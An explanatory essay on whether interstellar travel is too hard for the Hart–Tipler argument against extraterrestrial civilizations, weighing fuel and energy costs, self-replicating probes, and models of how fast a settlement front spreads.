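# Is interstellar travel too hard for the Hart–Tipler argument?

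## What did Hart and Tipler argue, and which step does the difficulty of travel attack?

According to the Hart–Tipler argument, if other technological civilizations existed in our Galaxy, their colonists or machines would have reached the Earth long ago. None are here, so there are probably no such civilizations. The astrophysicist Michael Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, made the case for colonists. The mathematical physicist Frank Tipler (1981), in *Els éssers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (the Catalan translation of a paper from 1980), extended it to machines. Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off NASA's search for alien radio signals in 1981, according to Gray (2016), in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox*.

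An obvious reply is that aliens exist but the trip is too hard. The Galaxy's disc is about 100,000 light-years across (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year) and holds roughly 100 billion stars. Sirius, one of the nearest, is almost nine light-years away. A ship moving at a tenth of the speed of light (0.1c) would take 88 years to get there, and no spacecraft has come anywhere near that speed. "Too hard" can mean several things, and these challenge different parts of the argument.

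### Hart's argument

Hart starts from what he calls Fact A: "There are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now." He allows for past visitors, as long as none of them settled. He thinks Fact A needs an explanation, and his is that there are no intelligent beings elsewhere. If there were, they would eventually have achieved space travel and then colonized the Galaxy, much as humans colonized the Earth, and they would be here now.

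He admits that this is too loose as it stands, since somebody might have a better explanation of Fact A. So most of his paper is a process of elimination. He sorts the rival explanations into four classes, which he intends to cover all the plausible alternatives:

- Physical explanations: some physical, astronomical, biological or engineering difficulty makes space travel infeasible.
- Sociological explanations: the aliens could come, but have chosen not to.
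- Temporal explanations: the aliens arose so recently that they haven't had time to reach us.
- Past visits: they came at some point, and they aren't here now.

Hart deals with the physical explanations fairly briefly, proposing nuclear fuel and ships on which several generations could live. He considers most proposed explanations sociological, and argues that these all share a weakness.

Hart argues that a preference for spiritual contemplation over space exploration could account for Fact A only if it held for every civilization in the Galaxy, at every stage of its history after it became able to travel. The preference might explain why the inhabitants of a planet of Vega stayed at home in 600,000 BC, but their culture could have changed by 599,000 or 598,000 BC. Even if it never changed, that wouldn't explain why any civilizations near Procyon, Sirius or Altair also stayed at home. Hart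 adds that a mechanism that works 90% of the time would still be insufficient.

Simple arithmetic, which Hart doesn't do, shows how demanding this is. If N civilizations each independently have a probability q of staying at home for their whole history, the chance that all of them stay at home is q^N. Hart uses 10,000 as an example value of N. With that value and q = 0.9, the chance is around 10^−458. For even odds of an empty Solar System, q has to be above 0.9999, so that fewer than one civilization in about 14,000 ever sets out.

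The exponent applies only if civilizations stay home independently. If a single cause holds them all back, one good reason is enough to explain their absence. Contemplation is a poor candidate for such a cause, but the laws of physics are a very good one because they are the same everywhere. The difficulty of travel deserves more attention than most other reasons for aliens to stay home because, if it makes the journey impossible, it does so for every civilization and passes Hart's test.

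Wright, Mullan and colleagues (2014), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies*, called the error that Hart had identified the "monocultural fallacy". It means taking a story that could be true of one culture of one species and applying it to every culture of every species. They add that the story would have to cover only a handful of cases if spacefaring species had arisen only a handful of times, but intelligent life would then be rare, which is more or less what Hart was arguing for.

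Hart also objects that nobody has proposed a way to test sociological explanations. This objection seems weaker to opponents of methodological purists than to Hart, because an explanation can be hard to test and still be correct.

Hart addresses the temporal class of explanations with a calculation. He asks how long humans would need to reach any given planet in the Galaxy if they were the first to try. In his scenario, they send expeditions to the 100 nearest stars, the colonies there send out their own, and so on. If nobody pauses between trips, the settlement front (the outer edge of the colonized region) advances at the speed of the ships. At 0.1c, it would cross most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists wait at each star for about as long as a voyage takes, the crossing takes about twice as long.

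Hart then rounds up to 2 million years and uses that as his unit of time. The Galaxy is about 10 billion years old, or 5,000 units. If the others simply started late, then the first spacefaring species took about 5,000 units to appear and humans, the second, appeared less than one unit later, which is a coincidence of about one part in 5,000.

The figure is rough because it treats the whole history of the Galaxy as equally open to civilizations, but excluding the first 5 billion years only changes it to one part in 2,500. A better defense of the temporal explanation would be an event that held every civilization back until recently. Wright and colleagues discuss gamma-ray bursts, violent stellar explosions that might have sterilized large parts of the Galaxy and were probably more frequent when it was young. These bursts could make the temporal explanation work, but they have nothing to do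 with how hard it is to travel.

Hart argues that explaining the absence of aliens by past visits relies on the kinds of explanation he has already rejected. A first visit within the last 5,000 years would be an even bigger coincidence than a late start. A visit 50 million years ago would involve no coincidence, but it would not explain why nobody else has come and stayed since.

### What Tipler changed

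Hart's argument requires colonists to keep wanting to travel onward. A front that travels 65,000 light-years in hops of 20 light-years makes more than 3,000 hops, and at each stop somebody has to decide to build more ships. Tipler's version removes most of those decisions.

Tipler proposed sending a self-replicating probe to another star. Such a machine is also called a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown that a machine could in theory build a copy of itself. When the probe arrives, it looks for raw material in asteroids and comets. It builds copies of itself and its rocket and sends them to the nearest stars, where they do the same. Once it has made enough copies, it can explore the system, or build a habitat there and grow members of its makers' species from stored genetic information.

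One willing civilization could fill the Galaxy by launching only a few probes, enough that at least one succeeds in reproducing. Later probes would be built from material at other stars. Tipler points out that the process would continue even if the makers died out. His argument also doesn't require a whole civilization to agree, because a single group within it could launch the probe. The q in the calculation above therefore becomes the probability that nobody in a civilization ever launches a probe that works.

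Machines also avoid some problems specific to living things, which is why the astronomer David Kipping (2026) argues in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* that biological expansion and expansion by machines should be treated separately. A biological species may settle only the worlds that suit it, and may leave gaps between them. This is much less of a limit for a machine that can work with rubble.

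Tipler's assumptions about rockets are modest. He argued that any civilization capable of interstellar radio should have rockets at least as good as ours, since humans built rockets some 600 years before they suspected that radio waves existed. His assumption about computers is far bolder, because the probe must have roughly human-level intelligence. He cited experts who expected such a machine within a century, and thought it could explore the Galaxy in under 300 million years with the rockets of his own day. He believed that humanity couldn't start immediately because it lacked the computer technology, not the rocketry.

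This shifts the difficulty from travel to building the machines. In March 1982, Physics Today printed several replies to Tipler under the title *Extraterrestrial intelligence*. In one, Jonathan Katz wrote that the whole argument rested on machines "capable of turning rocks into rockets", for which he saw no evidence. He conceded that living things are self-reproducing machines, but doubted that anyone would manage to build a simpler one. If he is right, the argument can't rely on Tipler's probes and has to fall back on Hart's colonists and all their separate decisions.

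### Impossible, not worth it, or too slow

People often name this argument after the physicist Enrico Fermi, because he asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. Gray thinks they misread the question, and that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel, not the existence of aliens.

The evidence comes from letters that Jones collected in *Where Is Everybody?* from the three other people at the table. One, Herbert York, recalled Fermi concluding that interstellar flight might be impossible, or "always judged to be not worth the effort", or that civilizations might not last long enough. None of the three remembered Fermi denying that aliens exist. But York's letter doesn't support Gray's claim that he "clearly recalled" the doubts about travel. York called himself "much hazier about these last remarks" and told Jones to probably discount them. Gray's reading is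 plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. In *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, a reply to Gray, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2016) points out that a problem's name has no bearing on whether the problem is real.

Gray's list of the argument's assumptions is more useful here. Interstellar travel has to be feasible, the Galaxy has to fill up quickly, the Earth has to be among the colonized worlds, and the colonies have to last. Doubt about these premises makes the conclusion doubtful, but Gray goes too far in concluding that the argument can't be valid because any of them might be false. Hart also argued for the first two. The difficulty of travel puts only those two in question, and it can do so in three ways.

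The claim that interstellar travel is impossible belongs to Hart's physical class of explanations, and if true it would apply to every civilization. It has to cover any payload at any speed, including a machine that takes 100,000 years to arrive, so showing that crews would die on the way or that ships can't get close to the speed of light isn't enough. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) states that expansion continues as long as the probes replicate faster than they fail. If each probe launches ten copies and one in nine of them arrives and does the same, their number still grows. So a defender of impossibility has to show that each probe would leave, on average, no more than one working successor.

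One can also claim that interstellar travel is possible but not worth the effort. Frank Drake, a radio astronomer and a pioneer of the search for alien signals, argued this in *Physics Today*. He accused Tipler of assuming "the possible to be the inevitable", and suspected that aliens would rather spend their resources on a good life in their own planetary system. This objection belongs in Hart's sociological class, even though it sounds like engineering, because it is a judgement about what is worth doing. The physicist Freeman Dyson, quoted in *Broadband Searches for Extraterrestrial Technological Intelligence* (2026), called interstellar travel "a problem of motivation and not of physics". An objection based on motivation has to hold for every civilization at every time, and Fermi's version, as York reported it, does include the word "always".

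Michael Gerver, another of the letter writers, accepted that burden openly. He could easily believe that the probability of a species spending 30 billion dollars on a project with no return for 10,000 years is below 10^−10. That is small enough that every habitable planet in the Galaxy could have its own intelligent species and we would still see no probes. He supports the figure by pointing to how hard it is to get humans to fund projects that pay off in 10 or 20 years, but that is evidence about one species at one moment. The Vegans of 599,000 BC are a problem for his argument too. The cost objection would be stronger if no civilization could ever afford the project, however rich or patient, but it would then effectively be a physical explanation again.

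The remaining claim is that settlement spreads too slowly. Ships can fly and somebody wants to fly them, but the front of settlement advances more slowly than the ships do. The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman made the best-known case for this. Since it is a temporal explanation, it has to overcome Hart's coincidence, whose size is the crossing time (how long the front needs to cross the Galaxy) divided by the Galaxy's age. With Hart's crossing time of 2 million years, the coincidence is one part in 5,000. With Tipler's 300 million it is about one in 33, and with a billion years it is one in ten. So this objection can succeed by degrees, unlike the claim of impossibility. But the crossing time that matters is that of the fastest-spreading civilization in the Galaxy, because slow settlement by the others wouldn't keep its probes away.

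## Do distance and energy cost rule out the journey?

Hart conceded that energy might be an insurmountable problem for starships that burn chemical fuel. But he thought the problem was modest with nuclear fuel, and he gave a short calculation to show it.

### Hart's fuel calculation

Hart takes a ship of mass M travelling at 0.1c, which has a kinetic energy of 0.005Mc². Fusing a mass F of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007Fc². In principle a nuclear rocket could turn more than 60% of its energy into motion of the ship, but Hart assumes that it manages only a third:

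0.005Mc² = 0.007Fc² / 3

This gives F = 2.14M, so the ship and its fuel together weigh 3.14M. The ship also has to stop, and it must carry the fuel for braking while it speeds up. The factor of 3.14 therefore applies twice, and Hart gets a mass ratio of 9.88, which means the ship sets off with about nine times its own weight in fuel. At 0.09c it would need only 6.5 times its weight. Hart adds that ships might refuel from auxiliary craft, collect hydrogen on the way, or do without rockets.

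The answer depends heavily on the engine. A rocket's mass ratio is e^(v/u), where v is the change in speed and u is the exhaust speed, so a slower exhaust raises the mass ratio exponentially. Hart's 3.14 corresponds to an exhaust speed of about 0.087c. For Project Daedalus, a fusion rocket that the British Interplanetary Society designed in the 1970s, Tipler gives a speed of 0.16c and a mass ratio of 150 without braking, which implies an exhaust speed of only about 0.032c. With that engine, a ship would need a mass ratio of about 23 to reach 0.1c, and about 500 if it also has to stop. Hart's figure looks optimistic, but a mass ratio of 500 wouldn't violate any law of physics.

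For the 88-year trip to Sirius, Hart prefers a large, comfortable ship on which several generations live and die, because this requires the least from future science. The crew might instead spend the trip frozen, or drugged so that their metabolism runs 100 times slower. Aliens might also live longer than we do, and to someone with a lifespan of 3,000 years, a 200-year voyage could be "a diverting interlude". One of his more speculative options is a robot-run ship carrying frozen embryos to thaw on arrival, which is fairly close to Tipler's probe.

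### Drake's price comparison

Drake (1985) uses the same speed as Hart and gets the same energy. He supposes that colonists would accept a voyage of at most 100 years and that the nearest habitable planet is at least 10 light-years away, so they need a speed of 0.1c. Each kilogram then carries about 4 × 10^14 joules, which is Hart's 0.005c² in ordinary units. Hart finds this reasonable compared with the energy in a kilogram of hydrogen, whereas Drake compares it with what staying at home would require.

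Drake's alternative is to build habitats in orbit around one's own star. Lifting a kilogram from the Earth into an orbit as distant as the Moon's takes about 6 × 10^7 joules. Interstellar colonization therefore takes about ten million times as much energy per kilogram. Braking adds roughly another factor of ten, and with less efficient engines and heavier life support, he settles on a ratio of about 10^8. Even a minimal mission without braking would use 8 × 10^21 joules, as much energy as the United States produces in 100 years. With braking, it would use more than the country produces in 1,000 years.

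There would also be plenty of room at home, since the Sun gives off enough energy to support about 10^22 people. Drake acknowledges that humans sometimes do expensive things for no economic reason, such as building pyramids and climbing Everest. But they also stopped building Concordes, never built a mile-high tower, and cancelled the last Moon landings because of the cost. He thinks a civilization might send out a few colony ships and then stop because of the expense.

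This is a convincing argument about living space, but it is much weaker against the Hart–Tipler argument, because Drake allows that civilizations may judge the enormous costs of scientific missions acceptable and launch them. Tipler needs only one such mission, provided that the spacecraft can copy itself. Drake's ratio counts against expansion only if the home world has to supply the resources for every trip.

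In his 1982 letter to Physics Today, Drake argued that Tipler's self-replicating probe would have to carry a mining and materials plant general enough to work on bodies nobody could predict. It would also need instruments to survey the target system and a lot of fuel for braking and maneuvering. He guessed that the probe would weigh at least hundreds of tons and cost more than the Apollo or Space Shuttle programs, and that it might or might not achieve anything 100,000 years later.

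Drake could imagine promoting a mission only if it produced results within about 100 years. That requires a speed of 0.1c and about 10^22 joules if the whole process is 10% efficient. His huge energy estimate therefore depends on this time limit, and a sender willing to wait longer would need much less energy.

### Tipler's slow probe

Tipler proposed launching the first probes with chemical rockets. A probe would swing past Jupiter, fall towards the Sun, and fire its engine at the closest point. Centauri Dreams' *Assessing the Oberth Maneuver for Interstellar Probe* (2021) traces this idea to a book Hermann Oberth published in 1929. The maneuver works because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed, so a burn adds more energy to a craft that is already moving fast. At four solar radii from the Sun's center, a falling craft moves at about 309 km/s. If it gains another 13 km/s there,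 it will still be moving at 90 km/s after escaping the Sun's gravity.

Tipler's cruising speed is about 3 × 10^−4 c. He puts the mass ratio at 1,000 to leave the Solar System and at up to a million with braking at the destination. The physicist Gregory Matloff expects less speed from the maneuver, 41 km/s, which would mean a trip of about 30,570 years to Alpha Centauri, according to Universe Today's *Why Would an Alien Civilization Send Out Von Neumann Probes*.

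The table shows the kinetic energy per kilogram at different speeds (half the square of the speed) and how it compares with Drake's figure for a habitat at home.

| Speed | Energy per kilogram | Multiple of Drake's home figure | Years per light-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/s (10^−4 c) | 4.5 × 10^8 J | 8 | 10,000 |
| 90 km/s (3 × 10^−4 c) | 4 × 10^9 J | 70 | 3,300 |
| 3,000 km/s (0.01c) | 4.5 × 10^12 J | 75,000 | 100 |
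| 30,000 km/s (0.1c) | 4.5 × 10^14 J | 7.5 million | 10 |

Reducing the speed from 0.1c to 90 km/s cuts the energy by a factor of about 100,000 and lowers Drake's ratio from ten million to 70. The two sides accept the same physics and disagree mostly because they assume different speeds.

The actual saving is smaller because chemical rockets are very inefficient at these speeds. With a mass ratio of a million and about 10^7 joules in each kilogram of propellant, Tipler's probe uses about 10^13 joules for every kilogram it delivers. A 1,000-ton probe would need 10^19 joules, a thousandth of Drake's figure for a fast probe. That is about six weeks of US energy production, the measure Drake used.

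Tipler's cost estimates are less reliable than his energy estimates. In 1980 he estimated that a slow probe would cost under $1 billion. He thought that with three probes, at least one would very likely succeed, for a total of about $3 billion, or a tenth of the cost of the Apollo program. In his 1982 reply to Drake, he accepted a payload of 1,000 tons and lowered the speed to 30 km/s. He assumed that fuel dominates the cost and is as cheap as gasoline, and got $3 billion to $30 billion for a single probe, depending on where it is launched.

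Those figures imply a fuel price of about $300 a ton. At that price, a 1,000-ton probe with a mass ratio of a million would cost $300 billion, so the 1980 estimate holds only for a payload of about 3 tons. The rocket in the 1982 estimate would weigh 100 million tons if launched from the Earth's surface, as much as 30,000 Saturn Vs, and it is hard to believe that the fuel would be the expensive part. Tipler, however, considered it silly to launch from a planet's surface and expected the senders to start from the outer part of their system. He also allows a mass ratio of only 100 for braking from 30 km/s. With the best chemical exhausts, which leave at about 4.5 km/s, the ratio would have to be nearly 800.

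Still, $300 billion is only one and a half times the US defense budget for 1982, which Tipler gives as $200 billion. Even if his estimate is too low by another factor of ten, a rich civilization could afford it.

The original civilization would only have to launch one probe. Tipler suggests designing a probe that can reach 0.1c and sending the plans to the nearest star in a slow probe. The slow probe would build and fuel several fast ones there from local material, and these would do the same at their own targets, "with no further expense to the original species", as Centauri Dreams quotes Tipler. The drawback is that the senders would hear nothing from another system for 10,000 years.

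This plan avoids the cost of launching a fast probe from home, which Tipler put at about 10^14 dollars, including braking. He thought the cost might fall to 10^11 dollars within 400 years if raw materials kept getting cheaper relative to wages, but that is a long time to extrapolate a trend. Building fast probes at the target wouldn't be easy either. Tipler himself said that collecting enough helium-3 from Jupiter's atmosphere for a Daedalus-style rocket would take hundreds of years. If the machines can't build fast probes, they can keep building slow ones.

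### Would anyone pay for it?

A recent proposal is a small test of Drake's claim that nobody would pay for results so far off. In September 2026, a nonprofit called the Fermi Explorer Mission announced that it wants to send a probe towards Alpha Centauri by 2029, for under $15 million. The trip would take about 80,000 years. The nonprofit believes the launch would show that a species can set out for its nearest star at an affordable cost, and that at least one species tries, according to Wall (2026), in *Nonprofit wants to launch 80,000-year mission to Alpha Centauri in 2029*.

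The nonprofit hasn't shown this yet. Space Daily's *A newly formed nonprofit plans to launch the first spacecraft deliberately targeted* (2026) reports that in September the group was still raising money and looking for vendors, and had no finished spacecraft. Its budget is also tiny compared with Tipler's. But the founders care about the departure and don't expect to benefit from the arrival, whereas Drake assumed that a mission has to benefit the people who fund it.

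The design also shows that slow travel doesn't need Tipler's huge rockets. The craft would weigh 100 to 110 kg at the start, about 64% of it xenon for an ion engine. Its mass ratio would therefore be only about 2.8, not counting the launch into space. It would reach 23.6 km/s after repeated passes near the Sun. An ion engine needs far less propellant than a chemical rocket because it expels the propellant much faster.

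### Ten thousand years in transit

A probe launched with little energy still has to work when it arrives. At 90 km/s, the flight to Alpha Centauri takes almost 15,000 years. We know from the Voyagers, launched in 1977, how spacecraft hold up over decades, but nobody has any experience with keeping one working for millennia.

Tipler's answer was self-repair, which he thought the probe's computer could handle. He suggested nuclear power for the voyage, or chemical reactions if the probe used very little energy. Such a slow craft would also need precise guidance, because the stars drift at similar speeds, but he didn't consider this insurmountable. Fermi Explorer has the same problem. By the time it reaches Alpha Centauri, the system will be a bit over 6 light-years away, compared with 4.4 now, according to Centauri Dreams' *Fermi Explorer* (2026).

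Self-repair on this scale is still a hope. *The prospect of von neumann probes* (2022), an editorial for a journal issue on the subject, mentions Matloff's view that surviving long flights is an unresolved problem, and that keeping computer memory stable is part of it. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) suggests that a probe could switch itself off for long periods to save energy and limit wear. This would help preserve moving parts, but cosmic rays damage electronics even when they are off.

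The uncertainty also undermines Tipler's claim that three probes are enough. He borrowed a low failure rate from the Daedalus designers and treated the failures as independent. If the memory chips in one probe decay after 2,000 years, the chips in the other two will probably decay too, and sending 300 probes wouldn't help. The senders would need different designs or a long series of attempts.

Dust is much less dangerous to a slow probe, which hits as much of it per light-year as a fast one but with far less energy. At 0.1c, hitting a one-gram grain releases as much energy as 100 tons of TNT. At 90 km/s, it releases as much as about one kilogram, which a shielded probe might survive. Drake mentions the idea that undiscovered centimeter-sized grains make fast travel lethal, but notes that studies of meteors don't support it. Hart dismissed the danger from meteoroids and cosmic rays by pointing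 to the success of Apollo and Skylab, which is weak evidence because those missions stayed close to Earth and were far slower than any starship.

Braking may be the hardest part of the flight. The engine has to start after thousands of years, and if it fails, the probe flies past the star and never reproduces. Tipler's plan is for the probe to stop in the outer part of the target system and use solar sails to travel within it. Fermi Explorer won't test any of this. It will lose power once it leaves the Solar System, and should pass Alpha Centauri without slowing down, at about 2,600 times the Earth–Sun distance.

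Another worry is that faster probes will overtake the slow ones. According to the 2022 editorial, this is almost certain to happen within a century for probes that rely on gravity assists. That might be a good reason for a civilization to wait, but it doesn't help explain Fact A, since the faster probes would get here too.

### Rocks into rockets

Everything so far assumes that somebody can build Tipler's machine. Katz doubted this in his letter to Physics Today. He distrusted the experts who promised such machines within 100 years, a period he called "long enough that one won't be around to be proven wrong". He added that computers break down all the time and that nobody had built one that was at all intelligent.

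His best point is that a large human society can certainly reproduce itself, along with its mines and factories, but nobody knows how small such a system can be. Katz guessed that the smallest self-sustaining space colony would need 100,000 people, rather than the 100 that Gerard O'Neill, the best-known advocate of such colonies, might propose.

Tipler's Physics Today reply cites von Neumann's book on self-reproducing machines. Tipler also considered a human being to be a universal constructor, specialized for the surface of the Earth. These are good reasons to think that self-replication is possible, but they don't answer Katz's point about size. Von Neumann worked out the logic of copying, but not how many tons of equipment it takes to make a computer chip from an asteroid.

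Payload size matters because every energy figure above scales with it. If Tipler's 1,000 tons is too low by Katz's factor of 1,000, the energy for a slow probe rises from 10^19 to 10^22 joules, the same as Drake calculated for a fast one.

The engineer Alex Ellery is the main defender of the machines today, and he expects them soon (*Self-replicating probes are imminent*, 2022). He wants to shrink the factory by simplifying what it has to make. The 2022 editorial describes his plan to 3D-print machines from asteroid material, mainly using electric motors and vacuum tubes. Vacuum tubes perform worse than microchips but are much easier to make from rock. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, he adds that a probe could make nuclear reactors from lunar material.

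Ellery also addresses copying errors. In another of the 1982 letters, the physicist Gregory Benford warned that cosmic rays would alter the machines' instructions until the machines malfunctioned or turned on their makers. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes and a built-in limit on the number of generations. The codes seem like a sound solution for the software. He suggests regular calibration for the separate problem of worn tools and drifting measurements. The limit on generations would have to be high, or the probes would stop reproducing long before they had filled the Galaxy.

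Katz's letter is less convincing about intelligence now than when it was written. An AI system found Fermi Explorer's trajectory in about a week by combining known maneuvers in a way the team hadn't considered. Ellery doubts that language models are suited to running a starship, because they don't interact with the physical world, and prefers hybrid systems. Spacecraft are only starting to operate on their own. In 2027, the asteroid-mining company AstroForge plans to fly the first mission with no commands from the ground, according to Wall (2026), in *Asteroid-mining company AstroForge to launch world's 1st autonomous space mission in 2027*.

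Progress on replication is harder to find. NASA looked at a self-replicating lunar factory in a 1982 study, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) still calls full replication "a strong and dangerous requirement". Elon Musk described self-replicating spacecraft for SpaceX in June 2026, but only as a vision, as reported in The News International's *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX vision for self-replicating spacecraft ‘Von Neumann probe’* (2026). Katz can still say that nobody has turned rocks into rockets. But that explains Fact A only if no civilization in the Galaxy has ever done it, including any with a billion years' head start on us.

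## Does settlement spread much more slowly than ships fly? Sagan and Newman's answer

The settlement front can move much more slowly than the ships, because colonists need time to build up a new world before their descendants can send out more ships. Newman and Sagan (1978), in *Galactic Civilizations*, accuse Hart of "a fatal confusion" between the two speeds. They joke that American exploration of the Solar System is a fifth-order Phoenician venture. The Phoenicians settled Carthage, the Carthaginians settled ports in Spain, the Spanish reached America, and the United States launched probes to the planets. Each colony needed centuries or millennia before it could start its own venture.

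Hart allowed for a waiting time at each star about as long as the voyage. Newman and Sagan derive the waiting time from population growth and get a far longer one. The journal Icarus published their paper in 1981, but the figures below come from the 1978 report.

### The diffusion model

Newman and Sagan borrowed their equations from ecology, where a similar model describes how muskrats spread through central Europe after 1905. In one dimension, theirs is:

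∂ρ/∂t = γρ(1 − ρ/ρₛ) + ∂/∂x [D(ρ/ρₛ)^N ∂ρ/∂x]

Here ρ is the population density, ρₛ is the density of a full world, γ is the growth rate, and D measures how readily people spread. The first term makes a population grow until its world is full. The second moves people from crowded places to emptier ones, and a larger N makes them more reluctant to leave a world that is still half empty. Deep inside the settled region every world is equally full, so there is no net migration, and only migration from worlds at the edge moves the front outward.

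The settlement front reaches a steady speed of k√(Dγ), where k is 2 for N = 0, about 0.7 for N = 1 and about 0.45 for N = 2. D is one-sixth of the emigration rate (the fraction of the population that leaves each year) times the square of the distance between habitable worlds.

The standard inputs are:

- A growth rate of 10⁻⁴ per year, at which a population takes about 7,000 years to double.
- An emigration rate of 10⁻⁸ per year. This is roughly one ship with 10,000 people leaving the Earth every century.
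- A squared distance of 10 square parsecs. A parsec is 3.26 light-years, so neighboring worlds are about 3.2 parsecs or 10 light-years apart.

With these, the front advances by about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ parsecs a year, or 1.2 km/s. That is much slower than the Voyagers, and the front would take 26 billion years to cross the Galaxy's disc.

Newman and Sagan mostly ask the narrower question of whether our nearest neighbors should have reached us. They assume that a new civilization arises somewhere in the Galaxy every ten years. The longer civilizations last, the more of them exist at once, and the closer the nearest one is. Its settlement front reaches the Earth only if civilizations last more than about 33 million years, in which case the nearest would be some 42 parsecs away. Newman and Sagan think few last that long.

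The required lifetime isn't very sensitive to the inputs. It varies as the product of the growth rate, the emigration rate and the squared distance, raised to the power −3/8. If a hundred times as many people emigrate, the front moves ten times faster, but the required lifetime falls only to about 6 million years. If a tenth of the population left every century, which Newman and Sagan find prohibitive, civilizations would still have to last around 440,000 years with the other inputs unchanged.

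Faster ships would barely speed up settlement, because the front takes 2.6 million years to get from one world to the next, and a ship at 0.1c spends only about 100 of those years in flight. Newman and Sagan point out that even faster-than-light travel wouldn't change the analysis much.

The difficulty of travel instead lowers the emigration rate. Newman and Sagan cite an optimistic estimate of well over $100 billion for a colony of 10,000 people near the Earth. They argue that a larger colony that could safely cross parsecs might cost more than the whole planet could afford, given its gross product of about $10 trillion. This is a milder form of Drake's objection, since here the expense only slows colonization.

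### Jones's simulations

Eric Jones, the Los Alamos scientist who later collected the letters about Fermi's lunch, got a very different answer. He used a Monte Carlo model, which uses random numbers to simulate the spread of settlements. According to Newman and Sagan, he found it very hard to make the front move more slowly than about 10% of the ships' speed. With ships flying at 0.1c, one expanding civilization would then fill the Galaxy in about 10 million years. Jones himself gives 10 to 20 million years in a short paper on what he called "Hart's Paradox". According to *Estimates of expansion time scales*, a Los Alamos conference paper on such simulations, only extreme assumptions about growth, emigration or the range of the ships can slow or halt the expansion.

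Newman and Sagan attribute their disagreement with Jones to different assumptions about which worlds send colonists. In Jones's model, every full world does. The number of colonists is then proportional to the number of settled worlds, so both grow exponentially and the front keeps accelerating. In Newman and Sagan's model, only worlds on the frontier send colonists. A sphere's surface grows more slowly than its volume, so the front advances at a constant speed.

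Sagan and Newman defend the frontier rule on economic grounds. They argue that full worlds need almost all their resources for their own upkeep, while frontier worlds have materials to spare and shorter distances to cover. The point about distance is sound, but the one about resources is less convincing, because a new colony of 10,000 people is hardly better able to build a starship than an old world of billions.

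Sagan and Newman are right that exponential growth can't go on forever, because the settlement front can't move faster than the ships. But this limit doesn't determine how fast a steady front moves, and the frontier rule alone doesn't make it slow.

### Crossing the gaps

A bigger reason the front is slow is that the equation treats settlers as a continuous fluid. This is reasonable only if the edge of the settled region is much thicker than the distance between worlds. With the standard inputs, its thickness is about √(D/γ) = 0.013 parsecs, while the worlds are 3.2 parsecs apart. The equation therefore has the population spreading slowly through empty interstellar space and multiplying there, whereas real colonists would cross the gap in a ship.

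We can redo the calculation one world at a time. Suppose 10,000 colonists arrive at an empty planet, and their descendants send out the next ship only once they number 4 billion, roughly the Earth's population in 1978. The population has to grow by a factor of 400,000, which takes 12.9/γ years. The ships fly at 0.1c, and only worlds on the frontier send them, as Newman and Sagan prefer.

| Growth per year | Waiting time at each world | Flight time | Time to cross 100,000 light-years |
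|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (the standard input) | 129,000 years | 100 years | 1.3 billion years |
| 0.1% | 12,900 years | 100 years | 130 million years |
| 1% | 1,290 years | 100 years | 14 million years |

With the standard growth rate, the front moves about 20 times faster than the formula predicts, and civilizations would have to last only around 3.5 million years for their neighbors' colonists to reach us. With 1% growth, the crossing time agrees with Jones's. So most of the gap between the two models comes from the growth rate and the fluid approximation, not from who sends the ships.

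Cost also matters less in this version, because each world has to pay for only one successful ship to the next. If each world sent one ship every 10,000 years instead of every century, that would add at most 10,000 years to a wait of 129,000.

Stars near the Sun drift at around 30 km/s, about 25 times the speed of Newman and Sagan's settlement front, and would carry any settlements with them. Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues (2019), in *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect*, criticize most earlier modelers for treating the stars as stationary.

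### Why should colonies grow slowly?

Since so much depends on the growth rate, Newman and Sagan need a good reason for choosing such a low one. By their figures, the human population grew about 0.06% a year in the centuries before 1750 and grows 1 to 2% a year today. They cite an argument by the astronomer Sebastian von Hoerner that emigration can't relieve growth as fast as today's. Even if we colonized at the speed of light, 2% growth would fill every habitable planet within reach in about 500 years, and growth would then have to slow down.

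Newman and Sagan conclude that every civilization must learn to keep its growth very low, whatever its biology or customs. This is a serious attempt to meet Hart's demand for an explanation that covers every civilization, because it rests on the mathematical fact that "exponentials defeat power laws".

But that limits a whole civilization's growth over the long run, while the speed of the settlement front depends on how fast people multiply on a new, empty world. A colony can grow by 1% a year for 1,300 years and then stop. The astronomer Jason Wright makes a similar objection in Nautilus' *Galactic Settlement and the Fermi Paradox*, where he sees no reason why small, sustainable settlements couldn't form a rapidly expanding network, as the first humans to spread around the world probably did. He also doubts that overcrowding is what makes people found new settlements. Jones (1985), in *Where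 Are They?*, attributes the decision to leave to temperament. Some New Yorkers he grew up with had never been west of the Hudson River and never meant to go, but he expects people with wanderlust to leave for the stars.

Newman and Sagan's most extreme case is zero population growth, in which civilizations need to last 13 billion years. Their formula puts the nearest civilization only 6 parsecs away in that case, so its colonists take 13 billion years to travel less than two steps between habitable worlds. They are this slow because the population stays fixed even when there are empty planets to fill, and it spreads out ever more thinly. Newman and Sagan call zero growth "an essential ethic" for any society that can colonize other systems. That may well be true on a crowded home planet or a ship, but it makes little sense for 10,000 people with a planet to themselves. The astronomer and novelist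 David Brin, in *Xenology*, thought the two had "tried to make excuses for extraterrestrials".

### Civilizations that last a billion years

Newman and Sagan concede that civilizations with lifetimes of 1 to 10 billion years could have colonized the Earth by now, even from much farther away. But they believe that the motives of such old civilizations "may have altered utterly", and suggest immortality as one possible cause. People who could live for millions of years would have a lot to lose on a dangerous voyage, and might also have to limit births very strictly.

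Hart's reply to sociological explanations applies here too, because the change of motive has to happen in every civilization. Even the slow front in the 1978 report travels 1,200 parsecs in a billion years. A circle of that radius around the Sun covers about 0.6% of the Galaxy's disc. If one new civilization arose every ten years, and they were spread evenly over the disc, roughly 600,000 would have arisen inside the circle between two and one billion years ago. If just one of them had kept expanding ever since, its colonists would be here by now.

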